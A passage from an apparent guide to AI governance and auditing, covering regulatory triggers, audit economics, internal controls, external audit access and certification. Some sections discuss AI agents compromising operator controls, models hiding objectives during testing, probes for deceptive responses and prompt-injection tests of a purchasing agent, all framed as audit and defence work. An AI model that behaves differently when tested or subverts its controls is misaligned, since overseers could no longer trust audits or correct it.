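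A trigger based on use also has gaps. C could leak 40,000 customers' records in a night, but it is not on the EU's list because buying stock is not a sensitive purpose. General-purpose agents are even harder to cover, because an employee can give one a new use without telling anyone. A vendor can also understate what its product does, for example by calling it a tool that "organises" applications.

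Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, apply based on computing power and, for the heavier duties, revenue. These figures are available before anyone decides where to install a model. This is useful when the developer's own staff are the first to use it, with the wide internal access that Kwon and Casper describe. The figures are also easier to verify than a claim about intended use. But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of an audit, but a small company can still build something dangerous.

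| Trigger | Catches | Misses | How an organisation could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | C, and agents with many tools | B, whose effect comes from people following its scores | Leave a tool out of the record, or have someone click "approve" without reading |
| Use | B, and other tools for decisions about people | C, and general-purpose agents with no fixed use | Describe the purpose narrowly |
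| Computing power or revenue | Developers of the largest models, before release | B, if it runs on a small model, and most companies that only use AI | Train just below the threshold, or split the business |

The same large model could run both A and C, so a threshold on computing power cannot separate them. It can only identify the developer of a model whose faults would affect both. The triggers therefore work better together than as alternatives. The wholesaler can set C's limits according to its access, and a legislator can require an audit of B because it is used for hiring. Neither decision determines what the developer of the underlying model should have to prove.

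### When an audit is worth its price

Suppose an external audit of B would cost $80,000. The employer's internal controls have a 5% chance of missing a serious fault, the auditor would find such a fault 60% of the time, and the fault would do $4 million of harm to applicants. All of these figures are invented. The expected harm that the audit averts is the product of the last three:

0.05 × 0.60 × $4,000,000 = $120,000

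The audit is worth $40,000 more than it costs. If the auditor had only a 20% chance of finding the fault, perhaps because the employer supplied only a file of scores, the audit would avert $40,000 in expected losses, which is $40,000 less than it costs. It breaks even at a 40% chance. A buyer may therefore gain more by negotiating for greater access for the auditor than for a lower fee.

The $120,000 benefit goes to applicants, but the employer pays the $80,000. If lawsuits and bad publicity would make the employer bear a tenth of the harm, the audit saves it only $12,000. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore refuse an audit whose total benefit exceeds its cost. The second half of step 4 is based on this calculation, which is also an argument for requiring such audits by law or making companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

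The calculation treats the chance of a fault as fixed, but an employer who expects an audit may be more careful. If that cut the chance of a missed fault from 5% to 3%, even the weak auditor would be worth hiring. Expected harm would fall from $200,000 without an audit to $96,000 with the deterrent effect and a 20% chance of detection, a saving of $104,000.

False assurance has the opposite effect. Suppose a clean report persuades recruiters to stop checking the scores, which raises the chance of a missed fault from 5% to 8%. The good auditor then averts $72,000 in expected harm, less than the fee. With the weak auditor, expected harm rises to $256,000, so even a free audit would leave applicants worse off than no audit.

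An audit's value also depends on when the report arrives and whether the employer acts on it. An audit of last year's applications comes too late for the applicants who wrongly missed interviews. If half the harm has already happened when the report arrives, the good auditor averts $60,000 instead of $120,000, and none if the employer changes nothing. Audits can also do harm, because a false alarm may lead the employer to withdraw a sound tool, and the auditor's copy of the applicants' data could leak.

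The price of an audit per buyer can be much lower when the product is the same everywhere. If twenty employers used B in the same way and the vendor commissioned one $80,000 audit, each employer's share would be $4,000, and even the weak auditor would avert harm worth ten times that for each. An employer with an unusual cut-off, or whose recruiters never open low-scoring CVs, would still need someone to examine its own part of the process.

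## Running guidelines and internal controls

Even if an outside auditor examines B, the CV-ranking tool, once a year, the employer's own staff have to oversee it the rest of the time. Guidelines alone are of little help to them. If a guideline says "Recruiters should treat the scores as advice", for example, nobody could tell whether a particular recruiter broke it on a given day.

### Turning a guideline into a control

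A guideline becomes a control when it has a named owner, a rule that somebody can check, a record of whether people followed it, and a consequence if they didn't. The table shows one guideline turned into a control for each of the three invented systems.

| Guideline | Owner | Checkable rule | Record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Keep confidential papers out of the drafting assistant" | Head of IT | A filter rejects any file labelled confidential | Log of rejected uploads | After a second attempt, the employee loses access until retrained |
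| B: "Treat the scores as advice" | Head of recruitment | For each vacancy, a recruiter reads 20 randomly chosen CVs from below the cut-off | The recruiter's name and decision on each CV | Interviews cannot start until this is done |
| C: "Buy from reliable suppliers" | Finance director | The payment program accepts only suppliers on an approved list | Every payment and every refusal | The program blocks the payment |

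*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) gives detailed advice on such controls. It was published by COSO, a body sponsored by five professional associations in accounting, finance and auditing. COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner who can change the tool and is responsible for the results, and that negligent oversight have consequences, as well as misuse. Documents should show what was evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, but COSO warns against so much paperwork that the tool stops saving time. This is professional advice with anonymous examples, and COSO offers no figures on whether companies that follow it have fewer failures.

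### Inventory and permissions

The first control is an inventory of every AI system in use, because nobody can restrict or test a system they don't know about. Each entry needs an owner and an access record. COSO also suggests regular scans or surveys to find "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff have adopted outside official channels.

The next control is least privilege, which means removing any access that a system's job does not require. Limits on the remaining access have to be enforced outside the model. A €2,000 limit in C's standing instructions is only a guideline, because C may misread it or a supplier's email may override it, so the payment program should enforce the limit. Temporary increases should have an expiry date, so that the higher limit for Christmas ends even if everyone forgets about it.

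COSO also recommends that people who can change an AI system's settings should not approve its output. For example, the purchasing manager could approve C's larger orders, while only the finance department could change C's limits.

Limits should be as strict as the possible harm requires, and an advanced model doesn't always need the strictest ones. The OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, tells its examiners that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This advice creates no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

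### Approvals and logs

An approval rule has to define precisely which actions it covers. If C needs a signature for any payment above €2,000, it could pay a €3,600 bill without a signature by splitting it into two payments of €1,800. The limit should apply to the total paid to the same supplier over a day or a week.

What the approver sees also matters. COSO compares two accountants who check an AI system's matches between journal entries and supporting documents. One approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. The other repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries. In the first case the company is relying on the AI, so COSO expects stronger evidence that the AI works. A clerk who approves C's payments should likewise see the supplier's invoice as well as C's summary of it.

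The wholesaler can test its approvals by adding ten false invoices a month to the queue. If the clerk approves six of them, the control stops only 40% of bad payments, even if every form has a signature.

For systems with a significant impact, COSO suggests logging prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and any plugins. C's log should also include any actions the payment program refused, since a run of refused payments may be the first sign of an attack. C must not be able to edit its own log, and somebody has to read a sample of it regularly. Logs can contain a lot of personal data, so they need access limits and their own deletion date.

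### Testing before release and after changes

Tests should include difficult cases. COSO describes a legal team that used an AI tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes, so the team sent doubtful faxes to a person. A quarterly check later showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse. The team restored the old version within 24 hours, but because it checked only quarterly, the problem could have gone unnoticed for nearly three months.

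Staff should therefore repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its data sources or its thresholds. The employer could keep 500 old applications, run them through B after each update, and compare the new scores with the old, overall and by group. If 60 applicants move across the cut-off, someone should find out why before recruiters use the new version. The employer can do this only if it knows about the update, so the contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance.

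An AI system's results can also get worse when nobody has changed the system. In another of COSO's examples, an AI process estimated a company's expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process failed to record the monthly cost. Staff caught the omission in a routine month-end comparison, a check that testing before release could not have replaced.

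### Incidents and the power to stop a system

An incident plan sets out who does what when a control fails. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. (US federal agencies have begun to use "super intelligence", or SI, for what they used to call artificial intelligence.) The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. Two easily overlooked practices are to check and protect the monitoring tools themselves, and to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work.

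The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. If C pays a false invoice because an attacker hid an instruction in an email, that falls outside the definition. The wholesaler's plan has to cover both kinds of failure. More guidance may follow. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents still need updating for AI.

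Somebody also needs the power to stop the system without asking permission. Suppose a fault makes C send a €2,000 payment every three minutes. If only one manager can disable C's login, and it takes an hour to reach her, C can send 20 payments, or €40,000. If any clerk on duty can disable it within six minutes, the loss is about €4,000. Clerks will hesitate if they expect blame for a false alarm, so the company should state in advance that it will not punish them for one. It should also run drills, which may show that payments already in the queue still go out, or that nobody remembers how to order stock by hand.

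### The three lines

Many large organisations divide responsibility for controls among three "lines". The first is the staff who run or use the system and operate its controls every day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who set limits and question the first line's decisions. In banks, the second line often includes the people who validate credit models. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

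For C, purchasing clerks would approve large payments, and a risk manager would set the daily limit and look into unusual refusals. An internal auditor might then pick 40 payments from the log and trace each one to an order, an approval and a delivery. The arrangement fails if one person works in two lines. For example, a compliance manager who helped choose B will find it harder to recommend withdrawing it. A small wholesaler may have no second or third line, and could instead pay an outside accountant for a few days' checking each year.

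Internal auditors are employees or contractors of the organisation they examine, so their independence depends on how the organisation sets up their jobs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out several conditions for independence, partly taken from banking. The auditors report directly to the board or its audit committee, work separately from the product and safety teams, and have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models. An engineer who becomes an auditor has a cooling-off period before examining controls they helped design. That last condition could be hard to meet at an AI company, because few people understand both auditing and the most capable models.

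A company can employ its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the organisation and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may dismiss their findings because the company is assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also sell the company consultancy, and the company may be reluctant to show it the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a combination, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in specialists. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and then brought most of it in-house by 2024.

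### What internal auditors need to see

Like an external auditor, an internal auditor can only draw conclusions from the available evidence. Gomez and colleagues divide that evidence into four kinds.

| Auditor access | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Structural: organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible on paper |
| Procedural: written procedures, system documentation | Whether the controls are well designed |
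| Operational: interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures in practice |
| Technical: logs, test results, the model itself | Whether automated controls work and how the model behaves |

An auditor who sees only the first two kinds can wrongly conclude that a well-written control works. Before its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but auditors who examined the work itself found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

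Gomez and colleagues say that if a company withholds technical evidence, its internal auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, had the research organisation METR review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence.

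Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. Board procedures may stay the same for years, while new ways of bypassing a model's safeguards appear constantly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between one annual audit and the next. They suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent ones for models and fast-changing controls, and automated checks where possible. Their paper is a design proposal. In December 2025, they saw little evidence that any internal or external check on AI companies covered the whole organisation in this way.

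### The NIST framework

Many organisations base their controls on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, so a vendor that says it "follows NIST" is describing its own practice. Buyers should ask which controls the vendor runs and what records it keeps.

NIST released the current version, 1.0, on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it. In July 2024 NIST added a profile on the risks of generative AI, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for another on critical infrastructure. The online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that cites the framework in a contract should name the version, because the advice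 may change.

### New York's guidelines without controls

New York State had AI guidelines but few internal controls to support them. In April 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of AI use at four state agencies between 2019 and 2024. The state had an eight-page AI policy, but according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, it lacked detailed guidance and had only two sentences on managing bias. There was no inventory of AI systems, and none of the four agencies had periodically reviewed their AI for accuracy and bias. The Office for the Aging said that it had initially been unaware of the policy.

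The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, even though the state's technology office had determined that the policy covered it. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the DMV was the only agency with a policy requiring review, but had no specific procedures to enforce it. The DMV disputed parts of the audit and said it had procedures for testing a separate system that checks documents. The reported findings concern missing safeguards, not how often any of the tools made mistakes.

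The state then built an inventory of AI tools but let agencies decide what to include. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that the first edition covered only 13 of roughly 100 agencies and listed 19 tools. It included Google Translate but omitted the DMV's facial recognition, in use since 2010, and had no entries from the State Police. Agencies could ask to keep tools off the public list for privacy or safety reasons, so some of the missing systems may have been reported privately. The technology office had not independently validated the entries. In June 2026 it also dropped a requirement that certain agencies assess risks jointly with it, leaving them to do most of that work alone.

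New York City has had similar trouble. In October 2023 it published a plan with 37 actions, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). The Comptroller had recommended three improvements to the city's own use of AI that year, and in August 2026 he found that all three were only "partially implemented", Smart Cities Dive reports. (He audited the city's enforcement of its hiring law separately.) The city still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that risk assessments were voluntary and that agencies reported their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which is progress but doesn't show the public whether anyone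 has tested them.

### Controls that exist only on paper

An organisation can write down every control in this sequence and operate none of them. Some signs are visible without technical knowledge:

- The owner is a committee, or somebody who left last year.
- Approvals take a few seconds each, and nobody has ever refused one.
- The test report carries a later date than the launch.
- The inventory lists only software that the purchasing department bought.
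- No check has ever delayed a release or changed a system.
- Staff know that they can stop the system but have never tried.

None of these is proof. A clerk may refuse no payments because C proposes only good ones, and the false invoices would help to show whether that is so. A quick check is to pick one of last month's decisions at random and ask for its log entry, the approver's name and the latest test of the version that made it. If staff need a week to assemble these, they probably don't use them in their daily work.

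### What an organisation cannot vouch for itself

The wholesaler can learn most of what it needs to know about C's payments from good internal controls, because it loses money when those controls fail. The employer's internal auditors for B, however, may be independent of the recruitment department but still report to a board that would have to pay for a replacement tool and perhaps defend a lawsuit, and no one in the company reports to the rejected applicants.

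If the employer announces that its internal audit found no problems with B, applicants cannot tell whether anyone compared men's and women's scores.

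## Commissioning an external audit

The employer could answer the applicants by having an outsider compare the scores and publish the result. The employer and applicants first agree on scope and criteria. The employer then chooses an auditor and arranges access, the auditor tests the system and reports, and the employer fixes what failed before a re-audit. The early decisions limit what the audit can find, because an auditor is unlikely to find a fault outside the scope or in records that nobody handed over.

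### Scope and criteria

The audit's scope should name the version of the system, how the organisation uses it, and the period covered. For B, the CV-ranking tool, "version 4.2 with a cut-off of 0.7, for every vacancy in 2026" is a usable scope, but "the vendor's hiring AI" is too vague.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can be correct for what was examined and still mislead people about the organisation. A developer might submit its safest product for audit while its staff use a riskier version internally, or it might loosen a filter after the audit. The employer could make a similar mistake by having the auditor examine only office vacancies while using a different cut-off for warehouse jobs.

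Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modelled on financial audits, which check a company's accounts against accounting standards. An independent outside auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law, standard or similar framework. The framework must be broken down into observable or verifiable conditions, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. Each condition must be precise enough for auditors to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain in practice.

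"B treats applicants fairly" is too vague for this purpose. The employer and the auditor could replace it with conditions such as these, in which the figures are invented:

- Two CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name get scores within 0.02 of each other.
- Over the year, the interview rate for women is at least 90% of the rate for men.
- For every vacancy, the log shows that a recruiter read 20 CVs from below the cut-off.

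If B met the first two conditions but recruiters skipped the reading for a third of vacancies, B would fail, and readers of the report could see why. Lam and colleagues want the criteria and at least some of the results to be public. They also want auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, which were only beginning to appear when they wrote in 2024.

The criteria should also state whether the auditor starts by presuming that the system complies. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that B complies, B may pass merely because too few women applied to reveal a difference. Under the opposite presumption, the employer has to produce enough evidence to show that B complies. The parties should write down the presumption and the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

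They also have to decide who runs the tests. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs them, from indirect verification, in which the organisation runs them and the auditor examines the quality of its evidence. They base their own procedure on indirect verification because it is more efficient for large organisations with internal auditors, and because they argue that people who run tests lack the distance to judge them. But they concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. With B, the employer gains by not finding a fault, so the auditor should measure interview rates directly and could verify the rest from the employer's records.

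### Choosing and paying the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the plants chose and paid their auditors, although the other rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

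Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed in the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent experts re-measured the pollution after 20% of visits, chosen at random. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

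The old system had produced very misleading reports. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates when 59% did. Overall, 29% of audit reports in the comparison group falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

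Increasing inspections alone achieved less. In another part of the experiment, extra government inspections raised the average number of inspections from 1.39 to 3.14 a year. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no statistically significant fall in their pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that matches auditors to plants.

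A vendor that picks and pays the auditor of its hiring tool creates the same conflict of interest, but other features of the trial are harder to reproduce in AI audits. A second team could repeat a pollution reading within days, using the same method. AI auditors often have no agreed measurement to repeat, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so an honest report had consequences. More auditors volunteered than the trial needed, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time for the specialised bodies that assess the safety of the most capable models. The trial also changed how auditors were chosen and paid, their fees, and how their work was checked, all at the same time, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

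An audit of B resembles the Gujarat audits more than an audit of a frontier model does, because a second firm can recompute interview rates from the same records. One employer cannot set up a central fund, but it can have someone outside the recruitment department choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance, and pay another firm to repeat part of the work. In Gujarat, re-checks cost about $180 per plant per year, just under a fifth of the fixed audit fee. At the same proportion, they would add about $15,000 to an $80,000 audit of B.

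Brundage and colleagues add several rules from financial auditing. The fee should not depend on the findings, the lead auditor should own no shares in the client, and people who move between the audit firm and the client should observe a cooling-off period. The audit firm should not sell consulting to the client or depend on the client for much of its income. Other professions often limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of annual fees. Before Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Even under these rules, an auditor may hope that a favourable report will bring more work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but they recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

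### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the grades of auditor access that later writers use. Each of the first three rows below includes the access in the rows above it. Access to documents and staff is separate, and an auditor can have it with any of the others.

| Auditor access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
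|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Chooses inputs and sees the outputs | That a fault exists, and how often it occurs in the test cases | Faults that no test triggers, and the causes of those found |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | How close the system came to a different answer, and some faults that are hard to find from outputs | Most of the internal causes |
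| Full internals ("white-box") | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, with the ability to train it further | Weaknesses that a guided search can find, and abilities that safety training has only hidden | What the developers knew, and how customers use the system |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, records and interviews | Whether people followed procedures, and where a fault may have come from | How the finished system behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

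Casper and colleagues give several reasons why an auditor needs more than a model's outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. From outputs alone, the auditor cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. With full access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use that to search for failures. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a harmful ability returns.

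Cen and Alur treat outputs-only access as the minimum, and value it because it provides evidence about the system people will actually use. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every part as well. An auditor can run the same output test on competing products, and repeat it after a developer changes the internal design. Documents can reveal what such a test would miss. For example, Facebook's ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made it justify the choice.

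The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because Casper and colleagues describe what a rigorous audit needs, while Cen and Alur describe the minimum for every audit. An auditor who receives only a file of past scores can't choose the inputs, and so has less access than either paper recommends.

### Access for the three systems

A, the drafting assistant, doesn't need an external audit. If the organisation wanted one anyway, access to A's outputs would be enough. An auditor could submit fifty government reports and compare A's drafts with the originals.

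For B, the auditor needs to submit CVs and see the scores, read the full application records and the recruiters' logs, and interview several recruiters. Access to the model's weights would add little, because none of the criteria depends on how the model works inside.

Nobody should test C, the purchasing agent, by sending real money to fake suppliers, so the wholesaler should give the auditor a working copy with the same tools and permissions but with invented customer records and a dummy payment system. The auditor also needs C's real settings and logs, to confirm that the copy matches the original and to see what C has done.

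The wholesaler probably rents C's underlying model, so only the model's developer could give an auditor the weights. An organisation that buys an AI product should therefore write the auditor's access into the purchase contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### What tests of behaviour cannot prove

Suppose the auditor sends the copy of C 300 emails with hidden instructions, and C leaks nothing. If C really failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be:

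0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor can be fairly confident that C fails on less than 1% of emails like these. But an attacker who sent 1,000 of them might still succeed several times, and the result doesn't measure how C handles tricks the auditor did not think of.

The difficulty is greater if a model behaves differently during testing. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. So more tests of the same kind can't prove that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

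A review of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments found that many call for assurances about hidden objectives or loss of control that outside auditors lack the access to check. The review acknowledges that its classifications depend partly on the reviewers' judgement of what access auditors can normally get. It also accepts that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias, check robustness within set limits and show that a model has a particular ability. Its argument therefore matters for an audit of a frontier developer but hardly affects an audit of B's interview rates.

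In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind exercise in which teams of auditors tried to uncover an objective the organisers had planted in a model. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools, methods for reading a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team without access to the data. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but the teams differed in both tools and data access, so the result does not show which mattered more. Unlike in a real audit, the organisers also knew what there was to find.

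Seth and Sankarapu cite another experiment that used linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic test scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Most alarms would still be false if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probes would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. An auditor could use the alarms to decide what to investigate, but not to conclude that a response was deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu also say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

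### Trade secrets and security

Companies often object that deeper access could expose trade secrets, personal data or the model itself. The risk is real, since someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that even partial access could allow someone to reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of internal data.

A company can reduce the risk of a leak and still give the auditor access. The auditor can work in a secure room on the company's own machines and take no copies away. International nuclear inspectors already work on site at sensitive facilities. The company can also provide an interface that lets a remote auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open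 research problem when they wrote. A third option is for the auditor to develop tests on a mock version of the model, which the company then runs on the real one.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend "clean teams", a practice from company mergers. Only named people see the confidential material, and they take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that can keep the model secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the company. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

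The auditor's tests also need protection. If a developer keeps the test questions and trains its next model on them, that model may pass the next audit without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. The auditor can also put distinctive marker text in the tests to help show later whether a model was trained on them.

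Contracts can set penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk from auditors to about that from employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. For B, a confidentiality agreement could reasonably cover the vendor's code and applicants' personal details, but it should not stop the auditor from publishing the criteria and whether B met them.

If the vendor refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, and point to comparable rules in financial auditing. For example, if B's vendor would not let the auditor submit pairs of CVs, the auditor should keep the condition about first names, record the refusal in the report, and not pass B.

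### Testing, reporting and repair

Before testing, the auditor has to confirm that the system being tested is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model partway through an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. For B, the auditor could take 200 applications from the live log, run them through the test version and check that the scores match. The auditor should also draw the sample from the employer's full records, not from a file prepared by the recruitment department.

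The auditor's report should include the audit's scope, what the auditor could not see and why, the conclusion on each criterion and the reasons for it, and any recommended repairs. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and record its objections, but not control the conclusions. The board should get the full report, and the public can get a shorter version if the auditor confirms it is a fair summary.

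Every failed criterion then needs an owner, a deadline and a test of the repair, which the auditor should run on new cases. Suppose B fails the condition about first names, and the vendor responds by deleting names from CVs. The original pairs of CVs will now get identical scores, but B may still mark down applicants who mention a women's football team. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that training a model on the examples it got wrong can leave the underlying problem in place.

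The report should also state which changes would make it out of date, such as a new version, a different cut-off or a new source of applicants. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same schedule as Gomez and colleagues recommend for internal audits, with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents. The employer could arrange a full audit every year and a shorter re-test whenever the vendor changes the scoring model.

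### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

Audits of the companies that build the most capable models vary so much in depth that readers learn very little from the word "audited". Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence the audit can support.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
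|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several versions and some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring failures in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial internals, internal safety documents and interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable test results | Secret systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
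| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

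At AAL-1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. Their example of a suitable conclusion is that, within a three-week evaluation, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A company that advertised this result as "independently proven safe" would be claiming far more than the auditors found.

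Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought the two highest levels might become feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, but the paper openly acknowledges how little the cheapest audits can establish.

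### Signs of a weak audit

A buyer, journalist or job applicant can spot many weak audits from the published report alone:

- The client chose the data. An employer could leave out the months in which B performed worst. A good report explains who drew the sample and how many records were missing.
- There are no criteria. Raji and colleagues see this problem in audits of companies' environmental and social records, where it is often so unclear what the auditor is judging that a certificate can become a rubber stamp.
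- No result could have counted as a failure. The report may only describe the system or offer suggestions, or the contract may have let the client block publication of bad news.
- There is no version number or test date, so nobody can tell whether the findings apply to the product now on sale.
- There was no follow-up. If last year's report found that recruiters were ignoring CVs below the cut-off, this year's should state whether they still do.

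## Relying on a certificate or conformity assessment

Few buyers can commission an audit of every AI product they use. A certificate lets them rely on an examination that the vendor has already paid for, provided they know whether the issuer examined a management system, a product or a person.

### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, an organisation's procedures for governing its AI. To certify a company, an outside body reads its documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. A companion standard for these certifying bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) attributes the need for specific competence criteria for these bodies' staff to the newness of the market. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, so bodies that issued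 certificates before then could not have been checked against it at the time.

Product certification for AI is less settled. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* describes a European technical report on the subject. The report's topics include gaps in existing schemes and how ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for bodies that certify products, could apply to AI.

A certificate awarded to a person, such as an auditor, shows that the person has passed an exam. If a vendor advertises "certified AI professionals", buyers learn something about its staff's training but nothing about its software.

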